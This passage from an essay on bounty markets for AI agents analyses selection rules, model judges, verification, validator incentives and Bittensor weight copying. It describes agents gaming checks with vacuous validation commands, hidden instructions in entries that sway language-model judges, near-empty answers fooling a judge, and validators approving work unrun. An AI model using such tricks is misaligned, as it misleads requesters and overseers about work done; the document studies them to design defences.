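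Curl responded by asking people, from 26 October, to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone could help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90% of earlier submissions had fallen below high severity. Ten days later, a free Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent it 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Each finding included material to reproduce the problem, and many included a suggested patch (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). A bounty market could require both, since a patch with a test that shows the fault takes less time to check than a long explanation.

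### Entry limits, fees and deposits

Curl also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time. This makes people finish work before starting more, but the limit applies to each account, and one operator may have many accounts. A cap on the total number of entries is harder to evade. If the cap is five and the platform accepts the first five entries, agents will rush to submit, so it is better to choose the five by past record or by lottery.

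An entry fee also reduces crowding. In the earlier example with a random winner, a fee of 4 credits doubles the cost of entering and reduces the number of entrants from 20 to 10. The platform can spend the 40 credits it collects on checking. If it adds the fees to the prize instead, entry still pays until there are 20 entrants, because they get back on average what they paid. Free starting credits weaken a fee too, since an operator can pay it from new accounts. (A fee can also cancel out what agents earn from lucky scores, a separate use that matters when a market pays for successive improvements.)

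A deposit is fairer to good entrants because they get it back. Curl's average reward was about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so a reporter who was right 5% of the time earned about $57 per report, and one who was right 15% of the time earned about $172. By this rough estimate, a $60 deposit lost on every unconfirmed report would have taken almost all of the first reporter's earnings and left the second with about $121 per report. It would also have deterred some honest beginners.

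The curl project considered charging reporters and decided against it, partly because international payments and refunds create extra work. A platform that already holds agents' credits can lock and return a deposit automatically. But the requester shouldn't receive the deposits from rejected entries, because it could then profit by rejecting good work.

A platform can also ask for short plans before allowing full attempts. If 20 agents each spend half a credit on a plan and the requester invites two of them to do the repair at 4 credits each, the agents spend 18 credits in total, compared with 80 if all 20 attempted the repair. The saving is worthwhile only if the plans help the requester pick agents that can do the work. A platform can test this by occasionally inviting an agent whose plan ranked low.

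## Choosing the single winning submission

Suppose ten agents submit repairs for the hanging program, and only one can win the bounty. The requester wants the repair that will work best, but nobody has run all ten for a month to compare them, so the platform needs a quicker way to choose.

### Six selection rules

| Rule | Procedure | Cost | Likely error | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
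| Requester's choice | The requester reads the entries and picks one | The requester's time for every entry | Picking what looks good on a quick read | The requester, who may also run one of the agents |
| First valid entry | The platform checks entries as they arrive and pays the first that passes | One check at a time, until one passes | Paying for a rough repair when a better one is on its way | Fast agents, and whoever writes the check |
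| Highest test score | The platform runs the same tests on every entry | Computing time for every entry | Missing whatever the tests leave out | Anyone who writes the tests or sees them early |
| Model judge | A language model grades or compares the entries | Usually under a cent per comparison | Reacting to tone, order or text aimed at the judge | Every entrant, through the wording of its entry |
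| Peer vote | Other agents vote for the best entry | Each voter's reading time | Votes from agents that have tested nothing | Operators with several accounts |
| Weighted mixture | The platform adds up several of the above | The cost of every part | One part outweighing the rest | Whoever can inflate the part that varies most |

The requester knows best what the program is for, but reading ten patches may cost more than an 80-credit repair is worth. A requester who can see every entry before paying can also copy one and reject them all.

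Paying the first valid entry saves work, because the other agents can stop once one has won. It suits jobs where there is a reliable check and any working repair will do. Agents gain nothing from tidying a repair that already passes, so the requester should expect rough code that only just passes the check.

Test scores work well when the tests measure something continuous, such as running time. If the tests only check whether the program still hangs, several repairs will probably pass them all, and the tie-breaker will decide the winner. If ties go to the earliest submission, the platform is again paying the first valid entry.

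### EvoMap's changing rules

Accounts of how EvoMap chooses winners differ. Ye and colleagues, whose data end on 30 March 2026, describe the mixture mentioned earlier of a Gemini evaluation, the GDI, execution history and votes, but they don't give the weights. EvoMap's reference page for language models, in a copy from 19 March 2026, lists similar criteria for its Arena, where assets compete for rankings. An AI judge counts for 35%, the GDI for 25%, execution for 25% and votes for 15%. Competing bounty submissions can start an Arena match, so the mixture may use these weights. However, according to the same page, winning a match earns no credits.

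A copy of EvoMap's bounty guide from 11 June 2026 describes a vote instead. Once the platform has promoted two answers to a bounty, agents other than the submitters vote for the best one. Votes from agents with a higher reputation count for more. If the deadline passes without two promoted answers, the requester chooses. EvoMap may have changed its rule between March and June, or it may have run both systems at the same time.

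Under the Arena's weights, the AI judge's score can easily decide the winner by itself. If Gemini gives one repair 90 points and an equally good one 70, the first gains a 7-point lead in the total. To close that gap, the second would need a GDI 28 points higher, which is more than the 27.5 points between the minimum for promotion (25) and the most a new asset could reach (52.5). Votes would rarely help, since 99% of assets had none.

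The vote would often not take place. If the usual promotion rate of 75% applied to the 1.33 submissions per bounty, the average bounty had one promoted answer. At most half of all bounties could then have had two or more, and the requester would have decided the rest.

EvoMap's similarity check could reduce the number of votes further. According to EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism*, the platform rejects an asset at least 95% similar to another author's work, and keeps one 80–95% similar as an unpromoted candidate. Two agents that independently fix the same one-line bug may write nearly identical patches. If the check applies to bounty answers, the platform would reject the later patch before the vote.

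The guide sets no minimum number of voters and mentions no payment for voting, so a single vote might decide a bounty. It bars agents that submitted answers from voting but doesn't mention other agents run by the same operator.

The GDI also affects which answers reach the vote and whose votes carry the most weight, because an agent's reputation rises with its promotion rate and average GDI.

### Why a higher GDI among winners proves little

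Winning submissions had a median GDI of 38.7, compared with 35.5 for the others. Ye and colleagues suggest that GDI may be a proxy for effective problem-solving. But the winners were chosen partly by GDI, so they would have had higher GDIs even if GDI were unrelated to problem-solving.

If the GDI were replaced with a random number, this effect would still make the winners of two-entry contests average 3.3 points higher on it than the losers. This figure assumes that the four parts of the mixture have the Arena's weights, vary independently and each have a standard deviation of 6 points, which is roughly that of the GDI among promoted Capsules.

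The actual gap between the medians was 3.2 points. The close match is partly luck, since Gemini's grades and the votes are unlikely to vary by the same amount as the GDI. Still, a gap this size could arise even if the GDI had no link to quality.

EvoMap could check for a link by running hidden tests on winning and losing submissions and comparing the results with their GDIs. It could also leave the GDI out of the decision in a random sample of bounties, then check whether submissions with a high GDI still won more often.

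### The cost of taking the highest score

Random judging errors cancel out in an average, but not when the platform picks the highest score. Suppose every repair deserves 75 points and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 5. The average of ten scores will be close to 75, but the highest will be about 82.7 because the winner is the repair whose score the judge overestimated most.

| Equally good entries | Average overstatement of the top score | Chance that at least one entry scores 80 or more |
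|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 29% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 58% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 82% |
| 20 | 9.3 | 97% |
| 100 | 12.5 | Almost 100% |

If the requester has promised to pay only for work worth at least 80 points, a single entry would wrongly pass 16% of the time. With ten entries, the requester would pay for substandard work 82% of the time. A contest therefore needs a higher pass mark than a single entry does.

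When entries differ in quality, choosing the top score helps, but the winner's lead is still partly luck. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score among ten entries will be about 10.9 points above average, but the winning repair will on average be only 5.4 points better than the typical one.

Scoring the winner again with an independent judgment removes the overstatement, because the new error is unrelated to the old one. The platform can also average several judgments of every entry. With four independent judgments per entry, the standard deviation of the error falls from 5 points to 2.5, and the overstatement among ten equally good entries falls from 7.7 points to 3.8. Neither method corrects an error that all the judges share, such as a preference for a particular tone.

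Extra entries also increase the chance that an inflated one wins. Suppose 5% of entrants inflate their work in a way that adds 10 points to the score, and all entries are otherwise equally good. An inflated entry wins 5% of the time when there is one entrant, about 29% of the time when there are ten, and about 76% of the time when there are 100. The proportion of dishonest entrants is the same in each case, but a larger contest is more likely to include at least one, and choosing the highest score favours inflated entries.

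### What sways a model judge

Model judges make it affordable to compare many entries. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report costs of $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons for five language models from 2026. Ten repairs form 45 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 90 comparisons and would cost at most about 66 cents at those prices.

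The study gave the judges pairs of answers in which one was better, then changed a detail that should not have mattered. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts by the 2026 models, compared with 37% and 21% for two models from 2024. These figures allow for verdicts that change even when a judge sees the same pair again unaltered.

Some models' choices still depend on the order in which they see the answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from one-half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so a platform that describes its judge only as "Gemini" doesn't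 disclose how much position affects the judge's choices.

Running such a judge again won't reveal the problem, because it can repeat the same mistakes. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did, which gave them a test–retest reliability above 0.95. It is more informative to show the judge each pair in both orders and accept a verdict only if the same submission wins both times.

Length no longer seems to help entrants. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between difference in length and the verdict. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), adding a rephrased version of the question made answers 77% longer but barely changed an automated scorer's marks, and repeating a whole answer lowered them slightly. Lukassen and colleagues found that padding the better answer made all five 2026 models more likely to reject it. An entrant that pads its summary to raise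 its GDI could therefore lose points with the AI judge.

Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone often changed the verdict, and the 2026 models were no less sensitive to tone than the older ones. Another model wrote the emotional versions and may have made some less clear, so the study may overstate the effect of tone.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. At the median, they cost one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models. But emotional rewriting cut the accuracy of a typical one from 99% to 42%, and all eight were sensitive to position. Adding a note that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26 and 27 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance in two of them, compared with 6 in the language model they were built on. A platform should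 therefore hide vote counts from its judge.

A panel of different models may add less protection than its size suggests. The cues that changed verdicts tended to do so on the same pairs of answers for both kinds of judge, with a correlation of 0.95. If three judges all mark down the same repair because it is angrily worded, its average grade will still be too low.

Even a nearly empty entry can score well. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers containing only punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. Judges trained to resist such answers accepted almost none. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a platform can use a simple rule to reject empty entries before judging.

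Text aimed at the judge is harder to filter out. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of research papers, some containing instructions hidden from human readers. For the Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini, these instructions lifted 65–76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold. The GPT-5 models were much more resistant. This is a serious risk for a market that gives a Gemini model the most weight in choosing the winner, because an entrant that can influence the judge directly doesn't need to improve its repair.

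The platform can convert entries to the plain text that a person would see, which removes hidden instructions but not visible attempts at persuasion. It is safer for the platform to require another check before it releases credits based on the judge's verdict.

Published accuracy figures give only a rough idea of how a judge will perform. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% agreement had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so chance alone doesn't explain the drop to 0.48. Part of the drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

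Judges' rankings also changed with the test material. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The operator of a market for code repairs would learn more by testing judges on its past bounties, using repairs known to have worked or failed.

### How a single prize rewards exaggeration

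Paying only first place also changes what agents submit. Forecasting contests show this clearly because the honest entry is a number. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they really believe. One example, the quadratic rule, uses the squared penalty suggested earlier for stated confidence:

score = 1 − (*y* − *x*)²

Here *y* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

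The rule works if every forecaster's payment depends on their score, but it fails if only the highest score wins a prize, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she expects 20% of the time. Reporting 95% instead raises her expected chance of winning to 80%, because she then wins whenever the event happens.

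| Her report | Her expected score | Chance of winning if the top score wins | Chance of winning under a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.84 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% (exaggerated) | 0.82 | 80% | 49.4% |

Exaggerating lowers her score by 0.02 points but makes her four times as likely to win. Real contestants behave this way too. In 2017, the data science platform Kaggle ran a contest to predict college basketball results. The winner modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

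Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest rule without randomness cannot always make honesty strictly the best choice. A forecaster can report any number between 0 and 1, but such a rule can only select her or not. Many different reports must therefore lead to the same result, so she sometimes has nothing to gain by choosing the honest one.

Their solution is a lottery in which better scores earn better odds. With *n* forecasters, forecaster *i* wins with probability:

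1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (score of *i* − average score of the others)

Scores lie between 0 and 1. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how her score compares with the others. She can't change the other scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. The table's last column shows the result.

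The drawback is that luck largely decides the winner. With *n* forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 100 forecasters has at most a 2% chance.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as learning about one event wouldn't change their beliefs about another.

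The better forecaster can need a very large number of events to win reliably, though. If one of two forecasters scores 0.02 higher on average, she has a 51% chance of winning each lottery. She would need about 6,800 events to have a 95% chance of taking the prize.

Small differences in skill are hard to detect even without lotteries. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a forecasting contest for AI agents that uses the quadratic rule. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market's forecast requires about 350 resolved predictions. An edge half as large requires about four times as many, so a leaderboard based on a few dozen forecasts would mostly reflect luck.

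Agents can gamble on repairs as they can on forecasts, even though the requester wants working code rather than a number. Suppose a safe repair always scores 70 points, while a risky redesign scores 90 points one time in five and otherwise fails. Against nine safe rivals, another safe repair has a 10% chance of winning and the redesign has a 20% chance.

This gamble can be good for the requester, because if all ten agents try independent redesigns, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. But the requester benefits only if someone can tell a successful redesign from failures that may look just as convincing.

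Exaggerated claims bring no such benefit, but a selection rule that rewards stated confidence will favour them, as Fradkin and Krishnan's simulated auctions did.

### Blind, rank and verify

A platform can use cheap judgments to decide which entries to check first, and leave the decision to pay to a stronger check.

1. **Seal the entries until the deadline.** In Foresight Arena, agents first submit a digital fingerprint of their forecast combined with a secret value, then reveal both after the deadline. They can't change their forecasts or copy each other's. A bounty platform could do the same with patches.
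2. **Blind them.** The platform removes agents' names, models, reputations, vote counts and stated confidence. It also converts explanations to plain text and rejects empty entries.
3. **Rank them.** A model judge compares entries in both orders, or the platform runs a quick set of tests.
4. **Verify from the top.** Someone with no stake in the result runs a full check on the highest-ranked entry. If it fails, the next entry gets the same check. The first to pass wins the bounty, and only then does the requester receive the code.
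5. **Pay nobody if every entry fails.** The requester gets the credits back.

With this procedure, if an inflated entry is ranked first, the platform wastes one check but the requester doesn't lose the whole bounty. Suppose a full check costs 3 credits, so checking all ten repairs would cost 30. If each of the highest-ranked repairs has a 60% chance of passing, the platform will spend about 5 credits on average. If the ranking is worthless and each repair has only a 20% chance, it will spend about 13.

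The full check will sometimes make mistakes too, and each additional entry it checks adds another chance of one. If it wrongly passes 5% of broken repairs and all ten entries are broken, the platform has a 40% chance of paying for one of them. Stopping after three checks would cut this to 14%, but a good repair would then go unchecked if three inflated entries ranked above it.

It is better to run a second, different check on any entry that passes the first. If the second check also wrongly passes 5% of broken repairs and their errors are independent, the chance of paying for one of ten broken repairs falls to about 2.5%.

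## Checking the work before the credits are released

A full check on the top-ranked repair protects the requester only if the agent that wrote the repair can't influence the result. That depends on who writes the test and who runs it. In the table, that agent has the most control over the first check and the least over the last.

| Check | Who controls it | How a bad repair could pass |
|---|---|---|
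| Tests the submitter writes | The submitter | The test always succeeds |
| Tests the submitter can see | The platform or requester, but the submitter can prepare for them | The code handles the tested cases and no others |
| Hidden tests | The platform | The fault lies outside the tests, or someone leaks them |
| Re-execution by others | Validators | The validators skip the run, or belong to the submitter's operator |
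| Inspection by the requester | The requester | The code looks good on a quick read |
| Results in later use | Nobody, if the submitter can't reach the monitoring | The outside service happens not to slow down |

The later checks aren't always better. Re-execution adds little if the submitter wrote the test, as on EvoMap.

### What EvoMap's sellers put in their tests

Each Gene on EvoMap can list validation commands for others to run. Ye and colleagues sorted the Genes by the quality of these commands:

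| Validation commands | Share of Genes |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Trivial | 18.2% |
| Legitimate | 15.8% |

They did this in two steps. First, they read 1,000 commands to learn how authors avoided real testing, then wrote search patterns for the tricks they found. The patterns catch commands that print "ok" or a program's version number, or check that 1 equals 1. A Gene counted as trivial only if all its commands were trivial. This step classified 16.0% of Genes as trivial.

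Second, they ran the remaining commands in an empty container, a sealed-off environment with the software needed to run them but without the Capsule. A test of a repair should fail when the repair is missing, but another 2.2% of Genes passed, so these Genes also counted as trivial.

A command's failure in an empty container is weak evidence that it is a good test. A command that runs a file called check.js will fail there because the file is missing, even if the file only prints "OK". Ye and colleagues therefore treat 15.8% as an upper limit. *Validation Safety*, a guide to EvoMap's client software, gives an example of an allowed script that prints "OK" if a file called required.txt exists. That script would count as legitimate. The guide's screening protects validators' machines from harmful commands, but it can let useless ones through.

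The second step would work better if the container kept the original hanging program and left out only the patch. A good test should fail on the old program and pass on the repaired one. The platform would also have to run the program's older tests, since a patch could stop the hang by deleting the feature that causes it.

Ye and colleagues write in their summary that over 84% of approved assets bypass quality checks using vacuous tests. However, the figure covers Genes, and most of those had no test at all. Among the Genes that had test commands, 54% had only trivial ones. EvoMap could reject Genes without commands, but many authors would probably respond by adding trivial ones.

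### Keeping the test hidden

ORO runs contests for shopping agents on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work. Competitors submit the agent itself, so ORO can run it on tasks its developer has never seen. According to ORO's *Evaluation Lifecycle*, an agent must qualify on public tasks before racing on hidden ones. ORO keeps the qualifying tasks public so that developers can practise on a stable set.

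Validators run each agent in a container without open internet access. The agent sees the shopper's request, the available tools and the step limit, but the accepted answers stay outside the container. A grader scores the record of what the agent did, regardless of any success the agent reports. Several validators can run the same agent independently, and ORO withholds the scores until shortly after the race.

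Having both public and hidden tasks is useful because an agent's scores on the two can be compared. An agent that scores 90% on the public tasks and 60% on the hidden ones may have learned those particular public tasks instead of learning to shop, although the hidden tasks could also be harder.

Hidden tasks become less useful over time because each published result reveals something about them. ORO can spread the cost of new tasks over a whole race, but someone requesting an 80-credit repair can't afford a new test suite. A cheaper method is to fix the form of the test in advance and generate the details after submissions close. For the hanging program, the platform could make the outside service respond after random delays of 1 to 60 seconds. An agent that knew this in advance would still have to write code that handles any delay in that range.

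### How often to check, and how much to take

A platform that can't afford to check every winner can check some of them and take a stake from any agent it catches. Let *V* be what a false entry would win, *S* the stake its owner would lose, and *p* the chance of detection. The average gain from cheating is:

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *S*

Cheating therefore pays unless *p* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *S*). For a bounty of 80 credits, ignoring commission:

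| Stake | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 320 | 20% |

If a check can miss broken repairs, the chance of detection is lower than the chance of a check. With a stake of 80 credits and a test that catches 60% of broken repairs, the platform has to test 83% of winners. If the stake is 20 credits, even testing every winner would not be enough.

*V* also includes everything else that winning brings. If the repair would later earn 120 credits from other agents' calls, *V* is 200, and a stake of 80 requires a 71% chance of detection.

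The formula applies to an agent that can't do the work honestly. A capable agent compares cheating with the profit from a real repair. Suppose a real repair costs it 20 credits and is sure to win, while a fake costs 4. With a stake of 80, the fake is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 10%. Light checking may therefore keep capable agents honest while incapable ones keep submitting fakes. The calculation also assumes an operator who weighs gains against losses, which an agent acting on its own may not do.

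A higher stake lets the platform check fewer winners without raising the average loss to honest agents. They lose more when a check goes wrong, but they are checked less often. Suppose the test catches every fake but also fails 2% of good repairs, and the platform checks just often enough to deter cheating. With a stake of 20 credits, it checks 80% of winners, and an honest agent that fails by mistake loses 100 credits in pay and stake. With a stake of 320, it checks 20% of winners, and the same mistake costs the agent 400. The average loss is 1.6 credits per job in both cases.

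A small operator may not survive a loss of 400 credits. A new EvoMap agent, which started with 200 credits at the time of the study, could not have put up a stake of 320. The platform could instead hold back the pay for an agent's last four 80-credit jobs and keep it all if any of them turns out to be fake. This deters cheating as much as a stake of 320, without asking newcomers for a deposit.

### Why validators skip the work

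Validators have a similar temptation, because a check takes computing time and the platform usually sees only the report. EvoMap paid validators for each report. A validator given a Gene with only trivial commands could have reported "passed" without running them, and no one could have told from the result.

EvoMap compares validators' reports to discourage careless ones. Under its reputation rules, a validator loses 5 reputation points for each report that deviates from the consensus. The penalty shrinks by 3% a day and takes about 76 days to disappear. An agent with the starting reputation of 50 would fall to 25 after five such reports in one day, and its credit income would halve.

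This rule rewards agreement, which matches accuracy only when most validators run the repair they are judging. Suppose a repair is broken and four validators approve it without running it. A fifth runs it, finds the fault and reports it. The fifth has paid for the computing and loses 5 points, while the other four lose nothing. If validators expect one another to skip the test, each does best by reporting "passed".

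To deter validators from approving work without checking it, the platform can plant repairs whose quality it already knows and penalise validators that misjudge them. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (Opentensor, 2024), a working paper on validators' incentives, suggests penalties proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of tasks that are planted. If a check costs 2 credits and one job in 20 is a planted broken repair, a validator that approves everything saves 40 credits for each planted repair, so the penalty has to be more than 40 credits. If only one job in 100 is planted, the penalty has to be more than 200.

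The platform can easily make planted jobs by taking a repair that works and undoing one essential line. They must look like ordinary jobs, because a validator that can recognise them will check only those. Opentensor left this approach for future work.

Peer prediction, a family of payment rules that compare validators' reports, needs no known answers. Opentensor proposes it for work such as image generation, where nobody can look up the right score. One version, in its simplest form, pays two validators:

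agreement on the same task − agreement on different tasks

Two validators are each paid their agreement on the same repair minus their agreement on two different repairs, where agreement is 1 if their reports match and 0 if they don't. Suppose 80% of repairs work and honest checks are always right. Two honest validators always agree about the same repair, and their reports on two different repairs match 68% of the time, because both work (64%) or both fail (4%). They earn 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 on average. Two validators that approve everything earn 1 − 1 = 0, because their reports also match on different repairs.

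The honest pair earns less when faults are rare. If 98% of repairs work, the average payment falls to about 0.04 units. To cover a 2-credit check, the platform would then have to pay about 51 credits per unit, compared with 6.25 in the first case.

A more serious weakness is that validators can agree by judging repairs on the same irrelevant feature. If both approve exactly the repairs whose summaries are longer than the median, their verdicts always match on the same repair and match half the time on different repairs. They earn 0.5, more than the honest pair, without running any code. Planted tasks would catch them, so a platform that uses peer prediction should still include some.

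### Bittensor's consensus and the validators who copied it

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes how participants called miners do the work and validators score it. Each group receives 41% of a subnet's new tokens, and the subnet's creator receives 18%. Validators earn more when their scores are close to those of the stake-weighted majority, although their earnings have depended more on the size of their stake.

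Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains why the network relies on agreement. A storage network can demand mathematical proof that a computer still holds a file, but no such proof exists for the quality of generated text. In each round, every validator divides a total weight of 1 among the miners. The consensus weight for a miner is the highest one that validators with at least half the stake support, and the software cuts higher weights down to that level. For example:

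| Validator | Share of stake | Weight for the miner | Weight after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 35% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 25% | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Validators with 65% of the stake gave the miner at least 0.30, and only C gave it more, so the consensus is 0.30. Depending on the subnet's settings, C may also lose part of its own reward. This stops C from overpaying a miner it secretly owns, but the same rules would apply if C were the only validator to notice that the miner was excellent.

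The system assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake, and it protects them less when their scores vary. Bittensor simulated a network in which honest validators held 60% of the stake. For the validators to keep that share, honest miners had to supply 60% of the useful work if scores didn't vary, and 73% if the standard deviation of the scores was 40% of their average.

Bittensor publishes the scores so that anyone can see how it distributes the tokens, but this also makes the scores easy to copy. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators used the published scores to calculate the likely consensus and submitted that. They matched the consensus better than any honest validator could, so they earned more per token staked, and they had no evaluation costs. Taostats' *Weight Copying* adds that new validators have another motive, since copying quickly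 produces the good results they need to attract other people's stake.

The main remedy is to hide scores until they are out of date. Validators submit encrypted scores, which are decrypted automatically at least one round later, or after about 72 minutes at the usual settings. Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* lists hidden scoring as on by default for new subnets, though a subnet's owner can turn it off. The August 2026 version of Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* still lists it as off by default. In earlier versions of the system, validators revealed their own scores and could wait to see everyone else's before deciding whether to do so.

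Opentensor tested the idea on about two days of records from 30 subnets in 2024. It simulated a validator with 5% of the stake that always copied the latest visible consensus. With delays of up to 19 rounds, or almost 23 hours, the copier earned less than the median validator in 20 of the 30 subnets. A one-round delay was enough in only five.

Even then, copying remained worthwhile in all 30 subnets. The copier's alternative was to hand its stake to another validator, which would keep 18% of the earnings, so copying was the better choice as long as it earned more than 82% of the median. The subnets have changed since 2024, but the test gives little reason to expect the current default delay to end copying.

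Hiding scores also fails when they barely change, because validators can copy old scores that are still accurate. Bittensor therefore advises subnet owners to demand continual improvement from miners. This is less of a problem in a bounty market, where every entry is new and has no earlier score to copy. The market only has to hide each validator's report until all the reports are in.

A second remedy, described in Bittensor's *liquid_alpha_enabled*, changes how quickly rewards respond to scores. A validator builds up a claim on a miner's earnings by giving that miner high scores. Normally the claim moves 10% of the way to its new level each round. Under the example settings for the new rule, it moves 70–90% of the way, with the fastest movement where the validator's score is furthest from the consensus. A validator that spots an improving miner early should therefore gain before copiers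 catch up.

The rule works only on subnets that also switch to a newer reward formula, Yuma3, which can give dissenting validators a smaller share of the rewards. In an example from Bittensor's *yuma3_enabled*, a validator with 20% of the stake splits its score equally between two miners, while the other validator backs only one. The first validator's share of the rewards drops from 20% under the old formula to 14.3% under Yuma3.

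Delays in revealing scores can also hurt honest newcomers. Bittensor gives new miners a period in which a subnet can't remove them for poor results. If scores stay hidden for longer than that, a subnet may remove a good miner before any of its scores count.

### Disputes and delayed payment

Some faults appear only after the requester has accepted the work, so a platform may keep the credits in escrow longer. This is hard on agents that pay for their own computing. An agent that completes five repairs a day at a cost of 20 credits each would spend 100 credits during a one-day delay and 3,000 during a 30-day delay. Paying part of the bounty on acceptance removes most of this burden.

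During the delay, someone has to settle disagreements. Abba Baba (2026), which runs an agent marketplace, argues that a 48–72 hour human review is too slow for agents that make decisions in seconds. Even so, one version of its rules has an administrator settle disputes. Buyers have 24 hours after delivery to dispute a result. The escrow then freezes, the administrator compares the request with the output, and the losing side's trust score drops sharply. For the hanging program, 24 hours may be too short, because the outside service might not slow down that day.

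Arbitova's *The arbiter* describes an escrow service that so far runs only on a test network. A single arbiter aims to rule on disputes within 72 hours. The blockchain can't reverse a ruling, but if the company later agrees that the arbiter was wrong, it may choose to compensate the loser from its own fees.

Requesters can also use disputes to get free work. Suppose an arbiter wrongly sides with the requester in 10% of disputes over good repairs. A requester who disputes every good 80-credit repair then gains an average of 8 credits per repair. To remove that profit, the requester would have to forfeit a fee of about 8.9 credits for each dispute they lost. Arbitova's fee is 2%, or 1.6 credits on this bounty. If only losing requesters paid it, the arbiter would have to make this mistake less than 2% of the time for the fee to deter false disputes.

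*ADRP* (2026), a proposed standard for disputes between agents, charges a filing fee. An agent can raise a non-binding warning, but only the person or organisation behind the agent can open a binding dispute. The arbitrator can release the escrow, refund it or split it. A split would suit a repair that stops most of the hangs, since the requester gets something useful and the agent did some of the work.

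Lido, a staking service for the Ethereum blockchain, applies penalties immediately when it has unambiguous proof and allows time for a challenge when a false alarm is possible. An agent market could likewise refuse payment immediately when a repair repeatedly fails a reliable test, and allow an appeal when a model judged the repair.

### Work that has no reliable check

A requester who orders a market analysis or a research paper may never learn whether its conclusions are right. The platform can still check parts of the work, such as whether the cited sources exist and the calculations are correct. But paying only for those parts would lead agents to put less effort into the argument.

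Dogah (2026), in *Traxia*, proposes a publishing system for research agents that relies on independent replications. Reviewers would also earn rewards for finding steps that look complete but contain no real reasoning. Dogah reports no results, and the plan for agents to stake their reputation on papers is only a proposal. Each paper would receive a score:

score = 0.40 × stated confidence + 0.35 × replication rate + 0.25 × completeness of reasoning

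A paper with no replications gets a neutral replication rate of 0.5. A paper with complete reasoning and a stated confidence of 99% scores 0.65 even if it has failed every replication. A paper with complete reasoning, a stated confidence of 50% and no replication attempts scores 0.63. A market that paid by this formula would let an author's confidence outweigh failed replications.

For such work, the requester could leave out the automatic score and offer a series of small jobs to an agent whose earlier work it has read closely. The agent could lose future jobs if it does poor work, and the requester risks only one small payment at a time. Newcomers would find it harder to get work unless the requester sets aside a few jobs for agents it hasn't tried.

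## Paying for successive improvements to a shared solution

A bounty for fixing the hanging program ends once an agent supplies a working repair. But a requester who wants the program to run as fast as possible has no obvious stopping point, and each faster version can build on the one before. A sponsor can run such a job as a continuing contest, in which every entry that beats the best score becomes the new public baseline.

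In several contests of this kind in 2026, entrants brought their own AI agents. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) describes one called better.codes. Entrants try to prove ever stronger security guarantees, measured in bits, for a problem that underlies some cryptographic systems. A program called Lean checks each proof, and the organisers publish the accepted ones so others can build on them.

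Publishing every improvement speeds up the work but makes it harder to decide who should be paid for it. Anyone can copy the best entry, one operator can enter under several names, and a fully automatic contest has no person to judge whose work mattered.

### How four common rules fail

*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) uses a small example to compare payment rules. Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4. Alice then raises it to 9, and again to 14.

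| Rule | Honest result | Trick | Result of the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all: $1,000 for the final best score | Alice $1,000, Carol $0 | A stranger copies Alice's version and adds 0.01 | Stranger $1,000, Alice $0 |
| Two prizes: $600 and $400 for the largest total gains | Alice $600, Carol $400 | Alice submits her two steps under two names | Alice $1,000, Carol $0 |
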